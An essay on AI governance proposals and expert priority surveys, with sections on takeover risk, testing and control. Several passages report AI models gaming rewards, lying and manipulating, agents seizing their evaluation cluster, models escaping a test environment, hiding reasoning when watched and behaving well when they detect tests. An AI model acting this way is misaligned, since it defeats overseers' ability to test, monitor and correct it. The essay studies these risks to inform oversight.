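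Early rules can lock in early mistakes in technical standards as well as in treaties. A law written in 2025 might have required developers to read their models' written reasoning. But according to *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026), GPT-6 Astra writes down much less of its reasoning when told that someone is reading it. A developer could therefore obey such a law and learn very little from the reasoning it read.

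Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, accepts that premature regulation could be badly conceived and obstruct progress, as might even pressure to follow voluntary standards. But a mature science of AI risk could easily take decades to develop. Karnofsky therefore recommends that companies adopt rough safety standards, find their faults in use and keep revising them, as they would the first version of a software product. Critics should then worry less about missing rigour and more about how often a company revises its standard and whether it eventually resolves the open questions it has listed.

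This deals with honest mistakes better than with bad incentives. Rodriguez notes that in 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. A company that can easily improve its standard can also easily weaken it. Legislators could leave the technical content open to revision while making it hard for the company to lower the standard on its own.

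### Adapting as AI spreads

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes current AI as a normal technology, predicts that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and argues that we should treat it as one. "Normal" here doesn't mean unimportant, since Narayanan and Kapoor also apply the word to electricity and the internet. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species, a habit they find among both optimists and pessimists.

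Their prediction depends on the steps between an invention and its effects. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides published by the World Bank, lists four: method, product, early adoption and adaptation. The language model is a method, and an AI code editor is a product built on it. Early adoption begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps. Adaptation comes when people change how they do things, for example by expecting software made for them personally. A test of a model measures only the first step, so scores can rise sharply with little change in the economy.

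If this is right, society will have time to respond to most harms as they appear. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, the ability to absorb damage and recover from it, over restrictions that make sense only if superintelligence is coming. They also argue that confining powerful AI to a few organisations would create single points of failure.

Evidence from 2026 supports the claim about the wider economy quite well. In June, Reed (2026) interviewed Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Irving described a massive "product overhang", meaning that people have only begun to learn how to use existing models and would still be finding better uses after ten years without a new one. When Reed asked why the benefits weren't already showing up in growth statistics, Irving drew mostly on experience with coding tools and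 thought it extremely unlikely that the economy had fully adopted them. Irving expects superintelligence within about two to three years, so this is evidence for slow diffusion from someone with no stake in the "normal technology" view.

Meanwhile, AI capabilities improved very fast. The Center for AI Safety has a test made up of freelance jobs that each take a person about ten hours. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said AI now did roughly 40% of them acceptably, up from less than 2% a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that this is still a test of models.

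However, some important effects do not have to wait for diffusion. An AI company can use a new model in its own research on the day it finishes training, without first persuading customers or retraining an industry's workers. METR, the testing organisation, examined this at Anthropic in a report that The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap* (2026) dates to 5 November. Christiano reads the evidence as consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled over six to twelve months, even after allowing for diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. Accidents can also harm an organisation whether or not it has adopted the AI involved, as happened when OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face.

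In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that many readers had warmed to their thesis because GPT-5 was disappointing. They found this strange, and asked how good people's evidence could be if one product changed their view of where AI was heading. That is a fair question, and it also applies to the people who shortened their forecasts after METR's report. Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read commentator on AI risk, reports in *AI #194* that Kokotajlo's baseline scenario now has an intelligence explosion in 2027. Mowshowitz thinks there is a substantial chance of passing the point of no return that year, but also that people have revised their forecasts too far. He advises being ready both for 2027 to be wild and for 2029 to look mostly normal.

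Resilience is not very controversial. Irving also wants governments to build defences against biological attacks, cyberattacks and possibly AI persuasion, because any country can do this without waiting for others. The disagreement is over whether resilience is enough. A society can recover from a failed power grid because people are still able to repair it, but a successful AI takeover would leave no one in a position to carry out a recovery.

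### Closing the gates to AGI

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, would rather nobody built AGI for now. *Keep The Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) rejects the idea that AGI is inevitable, or that a country must build it to be secure, because people who believe this stop looking for alternatives. Its ninth chapter, *Engineering the future*, proposes that humanity "close the Gates" to uncontrollable AGI and superintelligence, at least for a while, but build many other forms of AI that remain human tools. In a later series of essays, discussed on the institute's podcast, he expands on this and argues for purpose-built tools under meaningful human control, supported by legal liability, limits on access, safeguards outside the AI itself and international cooperation.

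In October 2025 the institute also organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward an Artificial Superintelligence ban in the US Congress.

The AGI ban Aguirre proposes would be seriously difficult to write into law, because the law would have to define AGI, and if Chen and colleagues are right in *Nature*, AGI has already existed for some time. A ban on superintelligence partly avoids this problem, since few people think superintelligence exists yet. It would still need a measurable threshold some way below superintelligence, because a regulator who waited until superintelligence existed might act too late.

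Another objection is that if one country bans AGI, another will build it instead. Trump refused to slow down because, he said, "whoever wins AI wins". Aguirre would answer that nobody wins if the system is uncontrollable. Only people who already think loss of control is likely will find that persuasive, so the argument for a ban needs an estimate of the danger.

### Plan A: a slowdown that both sides can check

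The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a course of action that its writers call Plan A, whereas Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* was a forecast. In the *AI 2040* scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen, a co-author, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of one year.

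Each country would regulate its own companies and could verify what the others were doing. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of Kokotajlo's interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that this is feasible. About 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Somebody could still run a secret project on smuggled chips, but it would fall behind the open ones.

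That last step depends on computing power remaining the bottleneck. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of 100 during the decade, the undeclared 1% could do as much as all of today's data centres. Plan A therefore relies heavily on its other main element, radical transparency about the research.

The authors don't expect the slowdown to feel slow. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. The authors think that even if AI were frozen at its present level, it would still bring a change on the scale of the internet over 20 years, and the plan allows AI to go well beyond that level. 80,000 Hours reports that economic output might double every year.

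They are less hopeful about politics. They gave Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo has since revised the estimate, according to Lawfare. Even if governments adopted it, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, and recommends the plan only because every alternative looks worse.

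David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, replies that companies that want to slow down can just do so. He sees their appeals to government as requests for protection from competition. Aidan Gomez, who founded the smaller AI company Cohere, similarly asks why a few dominant firms should set the rules for the whole world. Their suspicion has some merit, but companies can't easily slow down without government help. Amodei points out that competition law might treat a joint slowdown as collusion, and a single company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers every week. OpenAI did pause its largest training run, but only for a few weeks, to improve security after finding how good Astra was at hacking.

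Harris's objection about verification is more damaging, although it doesn't contradict the plan's cost estimates. The hardware may be cheap to build, but a government that wants to sign an agreement in a crisis needs it already installed.

### Christiano's case for slowing down now

Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training technique that made modern chatbots practical, and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. When he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, he said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level, as Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Two months later he gave the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

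*One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces the first lecture, which opens with the claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In a takeover, AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth. A president would be as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person would be to stop the US military.

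Christiano thinks training could lead AI to attempt a takeover. Developers reward models for high scores, which produces models that pursue them and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to do so. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents ended up taking over the computer cluster running their evaluation. Christiano thinks a takeover attempt would follow almost the same course. The main differences would be that the AI would also treat humans as obstacles and aim for complete control.

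The second lecture was about whether such an attempt could succeed. Christiano argued that AI had produced more mathematical progress in October than there had been in the previous decade, and asked what would follow if the same happened in machine learning. The two fields are alike in many ways. Machine learning is messier and depends more on scarce computing power, but it also receives far more money and attention, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). If progress continues as it has since 2018, in four years there could be billions of AI systems that think much faster than the best humans and outperform them at everything. Shutting them down would be difficult because anyone who stopped using AI would be at a disadvantage to those who continued, and the AI might disrupt attempts to agree on a shutdown.

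Christiano gave several probabilities that autumn, for different events and under different assumptions. Some come from an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

| Event | Assumption | Probability | When given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic loss of control within one year | none stated | 4% | September |
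| Catastrophic loss of control within three years | none stated | 15% | September |
| Loss of control within one year | none stated | nearer 10% than 1% | November |
| Superintelligence within one year | no slowdown | about 1 in 3 | November |
| Sustained acceleration of AI progress | none stated | about 2 in 3, up from 1 in 2 | November |
| AI takeover, no date given | the fastest and easiest route | about 1 in 2 | November |

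The one-year risk appears to have more than doubled in two months. Christiano attributes the change in outlook mainly to AI's results in mathematics and computer science and to METR's findings at Anthropic. None of these figures comes from a model. Christiano says that any number here is a subjective opinion and that there are no comparable past events to consult. The figures are best read as showing how alarmed a well-placed expert is. The 50% figure in particular is not a forecast, since Christiano hopes that developers won't take the fastest route.

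Many people would prefer to keep going and stop only when a model looks dangerous. Irving thinks even a pause of a few months at that point would be useful, because companies could move staff to safety work and use safer algorithms that are two to ten times slower. Christiano worries that pausing will be very risky by then. If a company holds back a superhuman model and its security is weak, someone may steal the model or the methods for making it. The company would then face a rival that has the same system and may take less care, so it could no longer safely wait. Christiano would slow down now and use the time to build the security, governance and risk management that would make a later stop possible. The proposal in the third lecture was to start with transparency and shared safety standards and work towards international coordination.

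The weakest step in the argument is probably the one from cheating on a test to seizing power. Mowshowitz, who takes the danger very seriously, lists several ways the escalation might stop early. An AI that took over its own evaluation might get its reward and lose interest. It might judge further escalation too risky, or people might notice while they could still reverse the damage. The Hugging Face agents went a long way without showing any ambition to rule, and one incident isn't enough to tell how likely that ambition is in a more capable system.

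Irving, however, gives a reason not to rely on good behaviour carrying over. Around 2022, DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions. After researchers trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. Irving expects a much bigger change when models become more capable than the people supervising them, and all the present evidence comes from before that point. Developers may not be able to repeat an experiment that produces a powerful and misaligned model, as they can with a weak one.

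### Disagreements about facts and about acceptable risk

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Christiano mainly about whether AI can speed up its own development before the rest of society has adapted. Better data could narrow this disagreement, but AI companies hold most of the data. Three METR researchers spent weeks at Anthropic reviewing private records, and Christiano complained that they couldn't publish the results in full. Requiring companies to disclose how much AI speeds up their research would be useful whichever side is right.

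Hanson's position depends instead on whether danger will be visible in time. The incidents of 2026 were visible, but future ones may be less so, because good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model detects that it is being tested. Rodriguez reports that Astra did so about half the time.

People also disagree about whether anyone could stop AI development. Irving thinks that fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could substantially slow it if they agreed to, but Christiano expects a shutdown to be very hard. These views are compatible, because Irving is describing a decision not to train new models, while Christiano is describing a struggle against capable systems that people already depend on. If both are right, stopping gets harder as AI improves.

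Even if people agreed on all of this, they could still disagree about what to do, because they differ on how much danger is worth accepting. *ModelTalk*, an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, asked how much an eighteen-month pause would set back cancer cures. For a rough calculation, suppose, very generously, that a safe superintelligence would end all human deaths as soon as it arrived. About 60 million people die each year, so a ten-year delay would mean 600 million deaths, or about 7% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than about seven percentage points. An eighteen-month pause would need to lower it by only about one percentage point.

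Christiano's 50% estimate for the fastest route is 35 points higher than Kokotajlo's 15% under Plan A. The two figures cover somewhat different events, and a takeover might not kill everyone, but they still favour delay by a wide margin. Someone who thinks that racing ahead carries a 5% risk of extinction would oppose delay, since it could remove at most five points. That disagreement is about facts, but a person who also gives weight to future generations might accept a ten-year delay to remove a single point, and no measurement of AI could show that this person is wrong.

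People also disagree about who is entitled to take the risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than one in ten, and the company continues to build it. Amodei maintains that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but Mowshowitz disputes that passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. The 2025 statement on superintelligence called for public support as well as scientific agreement, and even a convincing proof of safety would secure only the scientific agreement.

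## The safety, control and governance questions experts put first

Since 2023, several groups have asked experts what to work on first in preparing for AGI. The resulting lists overlap a good deal, but their order depends heavily on who answered and on the options the organisers gave them.

### The Millennium Project's three-phase study

The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* examines what governing AGI would require. The organisation, a think tank of futurists with more than 70 local groups, first collected the issues, then had people rate possible rules and institutions, and finally commissioned scenarios.

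In 2023 a steering committee wrote 22 questions, and the Millennium Project invited 55 experts from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Russia to answer any they liked. Three questions are about how AGI might emerge, three about values and alignment, eight about governance and eight about control. They include what to do if alignment turns out to be impossible and whether AGIs should have rights. The Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre runs, paid for this phase.

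In the first phase, some experts gave interviews and others wrote answers. For the rest, the project used statements they had already made online. The Millennium Project (2026) therefore overstated the number of interviews when it released its complete report in August and described this phase as interviews with 55 thinkers. The phase is better read as a collection of views that shows what worried leading figures in 2023, but not how many of them shared each worry.

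The experts' forecasts differed. Geoffrey Hinton had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it would take 20 years or less and could not rule out 5. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought the missing ideas would take at least a decade to appear and perhaps another decade to work at full scale. The project began because AGI might come in under ten years, and a superintelligence outside human control could follow if no rules were ready.

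The second phase was a Delphi survey, in which participants see one another's answers and reasons and can then change their own. Such surveys usually run in rounds, but the Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) describes a "real-time" version that stayed open from 15 November to 31 December 2023, so that people could revise their answers as often as they liked. The nodes recruited widely, on the grounds that a treaty would need diplomats, lawyers, politicians and ethicists as well as AI experts.

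The project's summaries list 335 participants from 65 countries. According to the full report, 338 people signed in, but only 229 answered any questions, and fewer than 200 rated each model of governance. About 39% of participants came from Europe and 3% from Africa. Three quarters of those who gave their gender were men.

Participants gave each of 41 possible rules for nonmilitary AGI a score out of 10. The rules would apply under a system in which each country would license AGI and a United Nations agency would certify that country's licensing procedure. The table shows the eight highest-scoring rules, followed by some that scored lower.

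| Proposed rule | Share scoring it 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable a human-controlled off-switch, its own or another AGI's, or prevent human intervention | 75% |
| An AGI must identify itself as AI, never as a person | 74% |
| Unauthorised people or machines cannot operate or change an AGI | 73% |
| People and automatic systems can turn an AGI off when it breaks its operating rules | 70% |
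| An AGI may not use subliminal or psychological techniques to manipulate people | 68% |
| Nobody may modify historical data or records | 66% |
| The UN agency can address and deter AGI arms races | 66% |
| An AGI cannot switch its own power, or another AGI's, on or off | 66% |
| The developer must prove safety before the UN certifies a national licence | 57% |
| Authorised third parties make unannounced inspections | 47% |
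| National law makes clear who is liable for what an AGI does | 40% |
| Software inside each AGI audits it continuously for governments | 29% |
| The UN agency learns from how inspectors verify nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties | 28% |

Participants were much keener on what an AGI should be like than on ways of checking it. This is odd, because a rule that an AGI cannot disable its off-switch is worth little if nobody can find out whether a developer has followed it. The format probably partly explains the difference. Participants could give every rule a 10 and did not have to give anything up to support one, so a desirable result would naturally score better than a means with obvious drawbacks. Some comments raised these drawbacks. One participant asked who would be an impartial auditor, and another thought real-time monitoring might be possible in totalitarian countries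 but very difficult in democracies.

The off-switch also had critics. Turning off an AGI could do serious damage if a hospital depended on it, and an attacker or a careless operator might do so. One participant suggested shutting down parts of a system instead of the whole. Another complained that "safety" was too vague for anyone to prove, and proposed starting with a few clearly unacceptable behaviours, such as self-replication and giving terrorists advice on biological weapons. This is probably the most useful suggestion in the survey, because an inspector could test for those behaviours. 60% gave top marks to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, although one participant pointed out that Asimov himself repeatedly showed them to be inadequate.

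### Five models of global governance

The survey then asked how effective five institutional arrangements would be. The percentages below come from the published counts. (The report's own figures for the first two models are a point higher, because it added percentages that it had already rounded.)

| Model | High or very high | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies, academics and civil society groups, assisted by narrow AI systems | 50% | 20% |
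| A UN AGI agency that shares some functions with existing international bodies | 46% | 24% |
| Decentralised AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 25% |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few internationally supervised centres | 42% | 36% |
| A UN AI agency with one division for narrow AI and another for AGI | 41% | 26% |

In the first model, each narrow AI system would do one governance task and report continually to people in the international body and national agencies. One supporter called this model much more realistic, given how the international system works. A critic doubted that a narrow system could judge whether an AGI had broken an ethical principle, and another participant wondered who could monitor millions of AGIs.

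The second would put a new UN agency in charge, with help from the International Telecommunication Union, the World Trade Organization and the UN Development Programme. Some participants thought countries would trust this more than the other arrangements. The main complaint was that these organisations are slow and political.

Decentralised AGI would emerge from the interactions of many developers, with no single owner, much as the internet did. The survey's example was SingularityNET, the network run by Ben Goertzel, who also took part in the other two phases. Supporters said that open development would let people respond quickly to harmful uses, and that it was going to happen anyway. One opponent objected that nobody is accountable without an owner.

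The most divisive proposal was for the supervised computing centres, with a treaty giving every member country equal access. Participants objected that the centres would attract hackers, that companies would lose their profits, and that governments would have to hand over military advantages. A serious objection to the two-division agency was that nobody could say which systems belonged in which division. The arguments over GPT-6 Astra suggest that this would be a daily problem.

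These votes cannot show which model is best. Even a random sample of 180 people would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and this sample was not random. Participants could also support more than one model, and two nearly opposite plans, a central UN agency and an AGI that nobody owns, received almost the same support. No model had the support of much more than half of the participants.

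### Five scenarios for 2035

For the third phase, five authors each wrote a scenario running to 2035. The scenarios range from failure to success. The authors were Goertzel; Mariana Todorova, who represents Bulgaria on AI at UNESCO; the futurists David Wood and Jose Cordeiro; and Jerome Glenn, who heads the Millennium Project. They had first drafts by July 2024, and the scenarios appeared in the complete report two years later.

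*Dateline* (Wood, 2024), a story published on a personal blog, describes a failure of governance. It begins with real warnings, including the Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which pilots could not take back control from software that was acting on faulty sensor readings. In the story, people keep finding excuses for such failures. In 2028, a group opposed to technology uses an AI model to make a virus that kills nearly a billion people. Governments make a brief effort to respond but still leave a stricter law unimplemented. Later, a religious sect's AI almost causes another disaster. People who want safer AI think the world will finally listen, while developers who favour speed conclude that they must go faster to reach superintelligence before people like the sect do.

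A story is not evidence that these events are likely. However, Wood's explanation of why a disaster might not lead to agreement is plausible, and the leaders reacted to the incidents of 2026 in a fairly similar way. Wood therefore wants people to agree in advance on the warning signs that would oblige them to act, much as MacAskill and Moorhouse do.

The study has had more influence than its statistics would justify. It led the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly to ask Glenn to form and chair an expert panel on AGI, whose members included Russell and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

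### What researchers rank highest

An older survey, *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), looked at companies instead of treaties. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts from AGI laboratories, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements about what the laboratories should do, and 51 replied. About 98% agreed that laboratories should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, bring in outside auditors, restrict how people use their models, and have testers attack the models to find weaknesses.

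Agreement at that level is little help in deciding what should come first. The survey is mainly of historical interest, because the leading developers do most of these things in some form, and the debate is now about how good the tests are and who checks them.

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divides technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and ranks them by "promise", the product of their average ratings for *importance* and *tractability*. Experts rated importance by how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10 billion of economic damage. They rated tractability by how far they agreed, on the same scale, that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The maximum promise score is 25.

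The table lists the five most promising areas, then three that scored high on importance but low on tractability. The number of people who rated each area is in brackets.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing whether models help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
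| Testing for deception, scheming, persuasion and awareness of being in a test | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Getting a model to reveal what it knows | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 |
| Securing the supply chain for AI software and hardware | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) | 13.71 |
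| Controlling who and what can gain access to a system | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |

The exact order means very little. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part, each rating about five areas in their chosen specialisms. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and if one of them had answered 3 instead of 5, it would have come sixth. Another 29 areas received too few ratings to rank. The published top 15 includes two areas whose tractability scores fall below the survey's cut-off of 4. The broader pattern is more reliable. Most of the leading areas are about measuring or monitoring what AI can do, and classical machine learning theory came near the bottom.

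Ranking areas by promise also puts slow projects lower, because an area scores worse if $10 million and two years would not take it far. According to the argument for preparing now, those are the projects to start first. O'Brien and colleagues recognise this, and recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years for security work such as protecting supply chains. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* describes a similar split between the cheapest useful steps, such as shared testing procedures, and many of the most important ones, which need institutions or governments to act and are among the hardest to carry out.

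Other documents categorize the problems without ranking them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international conference, divides technical research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems once they are in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by Bengio, groups the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole, but does not recommend particular policies.

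In April 2025, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out four areas of risk in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*:

- *Misuse* is harm that a user deliberately causes with an AI system, against the developer's wishes.
- *Misalignment* is harm that the AI causes although it knows the developer would not want it.
- *Mistakes* are harms that the AI causes without realising it.
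- *Structural risks* come from the interactions of many people, organisations and AI systems, where no single one is at fault.

They concentrate on misuse and misalignment because they think ordinary safety engineering can deal with many mistakes, and structural risks need solutions that one developer cannot supply. This is a reasonable way for a company to divide its work, but it leaves out some dangers that a wider group of experts considers most severe.

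In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed that wider group in a three-round Delphi study, asking 272 experts about 24 risks over the following five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts expected the most severe harm from dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. On average, they put the probability of a catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition. The confidence intervals overlap, so the order of these two risks is uncertain.

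When the experts assumed that people would adopt pragmatic safeguards, the number of risks they gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to 5. The remaining five were dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. Competition and false information dropped to 10% or below, which suggests that the experts thought ordinary measures could reduce these risks a fair amount.

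"Catastrophe" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. But $100 billion is about 0.3% of annual US economic output, and most people would consider losing it less bad than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have had different kinds of harm in mind. The probabilities they report are therefore not comparable with forecasts of extinction, such as the roughly 3% this century that they cite from an earlier forecasting tournament.

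### Why the lists differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the options each study gave its experts. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance, so their experts could not have put licensing first. The Millennium Project asked about rules for a UN licensing system and did not offer better tests of deception. Schuett and colleagues asked only about the conduct of laboratories.

The answers also depend on who was asked. Of those in the O'Brien survey who described their background, 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computer science and 7% in policy or governance. People who build and test models know how little anyone can currently measure, and they rated measurement highly. The Millennium Project's nodes included futurists, lawyers, officials and a few science fiction authors, who were more likely to ask what the public would want from an AGI. These participants wanted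 it to identify itself as an AI, not manipulate people's minds, and shut down when told to.

The two groups of experts might well agree on a system of independent monitors, although monitoring is where they most clearly appear to disagree. The technical experts ranked oversight of AI agents fourth, while only 29% of the Millennium Project's participants gave top marks to continuous auditing. But the Millennium Project's participants were rating software that would connect every AGI to government systems. Some of the technical experts were also concerned about direct government control, and told O'Brien and colleagues that money for monitoring should go to arrangements outside it.

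Self-selection probably explains some of the other results. Every area of research on interactions between AI systems came in the top 30 of the O'Brien ranking, but only 39% of respondents to the Millennium Project's survey gave top marks to protocols for dealings between AGIs from different countries and companies. The technical experts in the O'Brien survey chose which categories to rate, so those who rated this one may have worked on it. That survey was anonymous, and O'Brien and colleagues could not check whether respondents favoured their own fields. The top 30 was also not very exclusive, since the survey had enough answers to rank only 76 areas.

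The lists agree in places, but they are not fully independent. Bengio's views are in the first phase of the Millennium Project's study, and he also helped write the Singapore Consensus, chaired the *International AI Safety Report* and sat on the UN panel. Russell took part in the first two phases of the study, the Singapore Consensus and the panel. The same worry may appear in four documents partly because the same few people helped produce them. The 272 experts in the Delphi study are a broader check. They share the general concern about dangerous capabilities and add competition and power to the list.

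### Alignment: what to aim for, and whether good conduct is real

One alignment question that recurs in these lists is how to specify what an AI system should aim for. Half of the Millennium Project's participants gave top marks to proof that an AGI follows agreed international principles, such as those of UNESCO and the OECD, and 49% gave top marks to auditing training material for bias and shared human values. Critics replied that values differ between cultures, that nobody could audit a dataset of trillions of words, and that we cannot prove alignment even between two people. Managing conflicts between values came tenth in the O'Brien ranking.

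People want an answer before AGI arrives because someone can usually correct the bad result of a mistake in a weak system's aims, whereas a system that acts alone for long periods may do a great deal before anybody notices. Christiano makes a similar point about training, explaining that models cheat because a score is only a rough substitute for what developers want.

By 2026 developers could reduce some specific kinds of misconduct. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra in OpenAI's test of unauthorised hacking is good evidence that training can teach a model a clear rule. It does not show how a model will act in situations the rules don't cover, or whose values it should follow when people disagree.

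The other question is how to tell whether a model behaves well only because it thinks it is being tested. Suppose a model notices half of its tests, as Astra did, and behaves perfectly whenever it does. If testers see misconduct in 5% of runs, the model is misbehaving in 10% of the runs it doesn't recognise as tests. A more capable model with the same 10% rate might notice 95% of its tests, and testers would then see misconduct in only 0.5% of runs. They could easily conclude that the newer model was much safer when it was only better at recognising tests.

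This needs an answer in advance because most other safeguards, such as licences, promises to stop at a dangerous level of ability, and decisions to release a model, rely on test results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that reliable testing before release has become harder as models get better at telling tests from real use. Sixteen of the technical experts rated research on uncovering hidden abilities, more than rated any other area. They gave it a tractability score of 4.25, so they thought money could help. One of them cautioned that it is easier to find an ability that researchers already suspect than one they have not thought of.

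### Control: who can stop a system, and whether the means still work

The rule with the most support in the Millennium Project's survey, strongly favoured by 75% of participants, requires an off-switch that an AGI could not disable. Somebody has to control that switch. For a model that runs only on its developer's computers, this is the developer, perhaps under government orders. But nobody can switch off every copy of an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run its trained parameters. The participants did not fully address this problem, and 45% rated decentralised AGI without an owner as highly effective. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth endorsed both ideas, although it is hard to see who would control the off-switch for a system that nobody owns.

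The authority to stop a system has to be in place early for practical reasons. Officials would need to know whom to call, and operators of hospitals or power grids would need a way to manage without the AI. People also come to depend on a system more as they use it. A government could order a company to withdraw a new model in its first week with little disruption, but the same order might be almost impossible to carry out once much of the economy ran on that model.

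In 2026 the companies hold most of this power. OpenAI can itself stop suspicious activity on Astra, but the US government could review the model before release only under a voluntary arrangement.

A method of stopping an AI system may fail on a more capable version, and developers update models often. The people who rely on a safeguard therefore need new evidence that it works after each major change, ideally from someone other than the developer. In the O'Brien survey, monitoring of agents received nine ratings for each question, the most of any area in the top five. The experts surveyed also ranked controls for models that might not be trustworthy in the top 15.

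Waiting for a failure is a risky way to find out whether a control works, because a failure could make an AGI harder to control afterwards. The failures so far have come early enough to learn from. The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 showed that a closed test environment was less secure than its operators believed, and OpenAI's tests of Astra showed that monitoring can get harder from one model to the next. Together these make a strong case for regular independent checks, but they don't support any particular method of control as strongly.

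### Governance: who licenses, who inspects and who answers for harm

Licensing comes up throughout the Millennium Project's study, but participants disagreed about how it should work. One preferred the civil aviation model, in which countries license pilots and aircraft themselves and coordinate through a UN body. Another preferred the medicines model, in which a company must test its product and report the results before selling it, and a regulator can later withdraw permission. The second model puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it assumes that a regulator can tell a good test from a bad one. Licensing AGI therefore depends on progress in working out how tests should be conducted.

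The case for deciding before AGI is that a licence meant to prevent harm cannot do so if it comes after the system. A few participants agreed with Hanson that no global model would work until AGI was mature and people understood how it failed. Others expected AGI to come first from military research, which the proposed licences would not cover. In 2026 there is still no international regime specifically for AGI, and neither the US review of Astra nor the European Commission's powers amount to a licence.

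Inspection got less support than the more attractive benefits promised from licensing. 47% strongly favoured unannounced visits, and 40% favoured letting a UN agency look at an AGI's code at random while protecting trade secrets. One participant suggested it might be better to give national agencies access and have them report to the UN, because some countries could find it difficult to let a UN agency see the code. This seems a sensible compromise for ordinary safety rules, but it would not reassure a rival state that suspected the national agency of hiding something.

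Inspectors need training, legal access and equipment, and the history of nuclear safeguards suggests that putting these in place can take decades. The closest thing to this kind of inspection in 2026 was METR's review at Anthropic. The review is evidence that detailed inspection is possible, but it was voluntary, so Anthropic can decline the next one.

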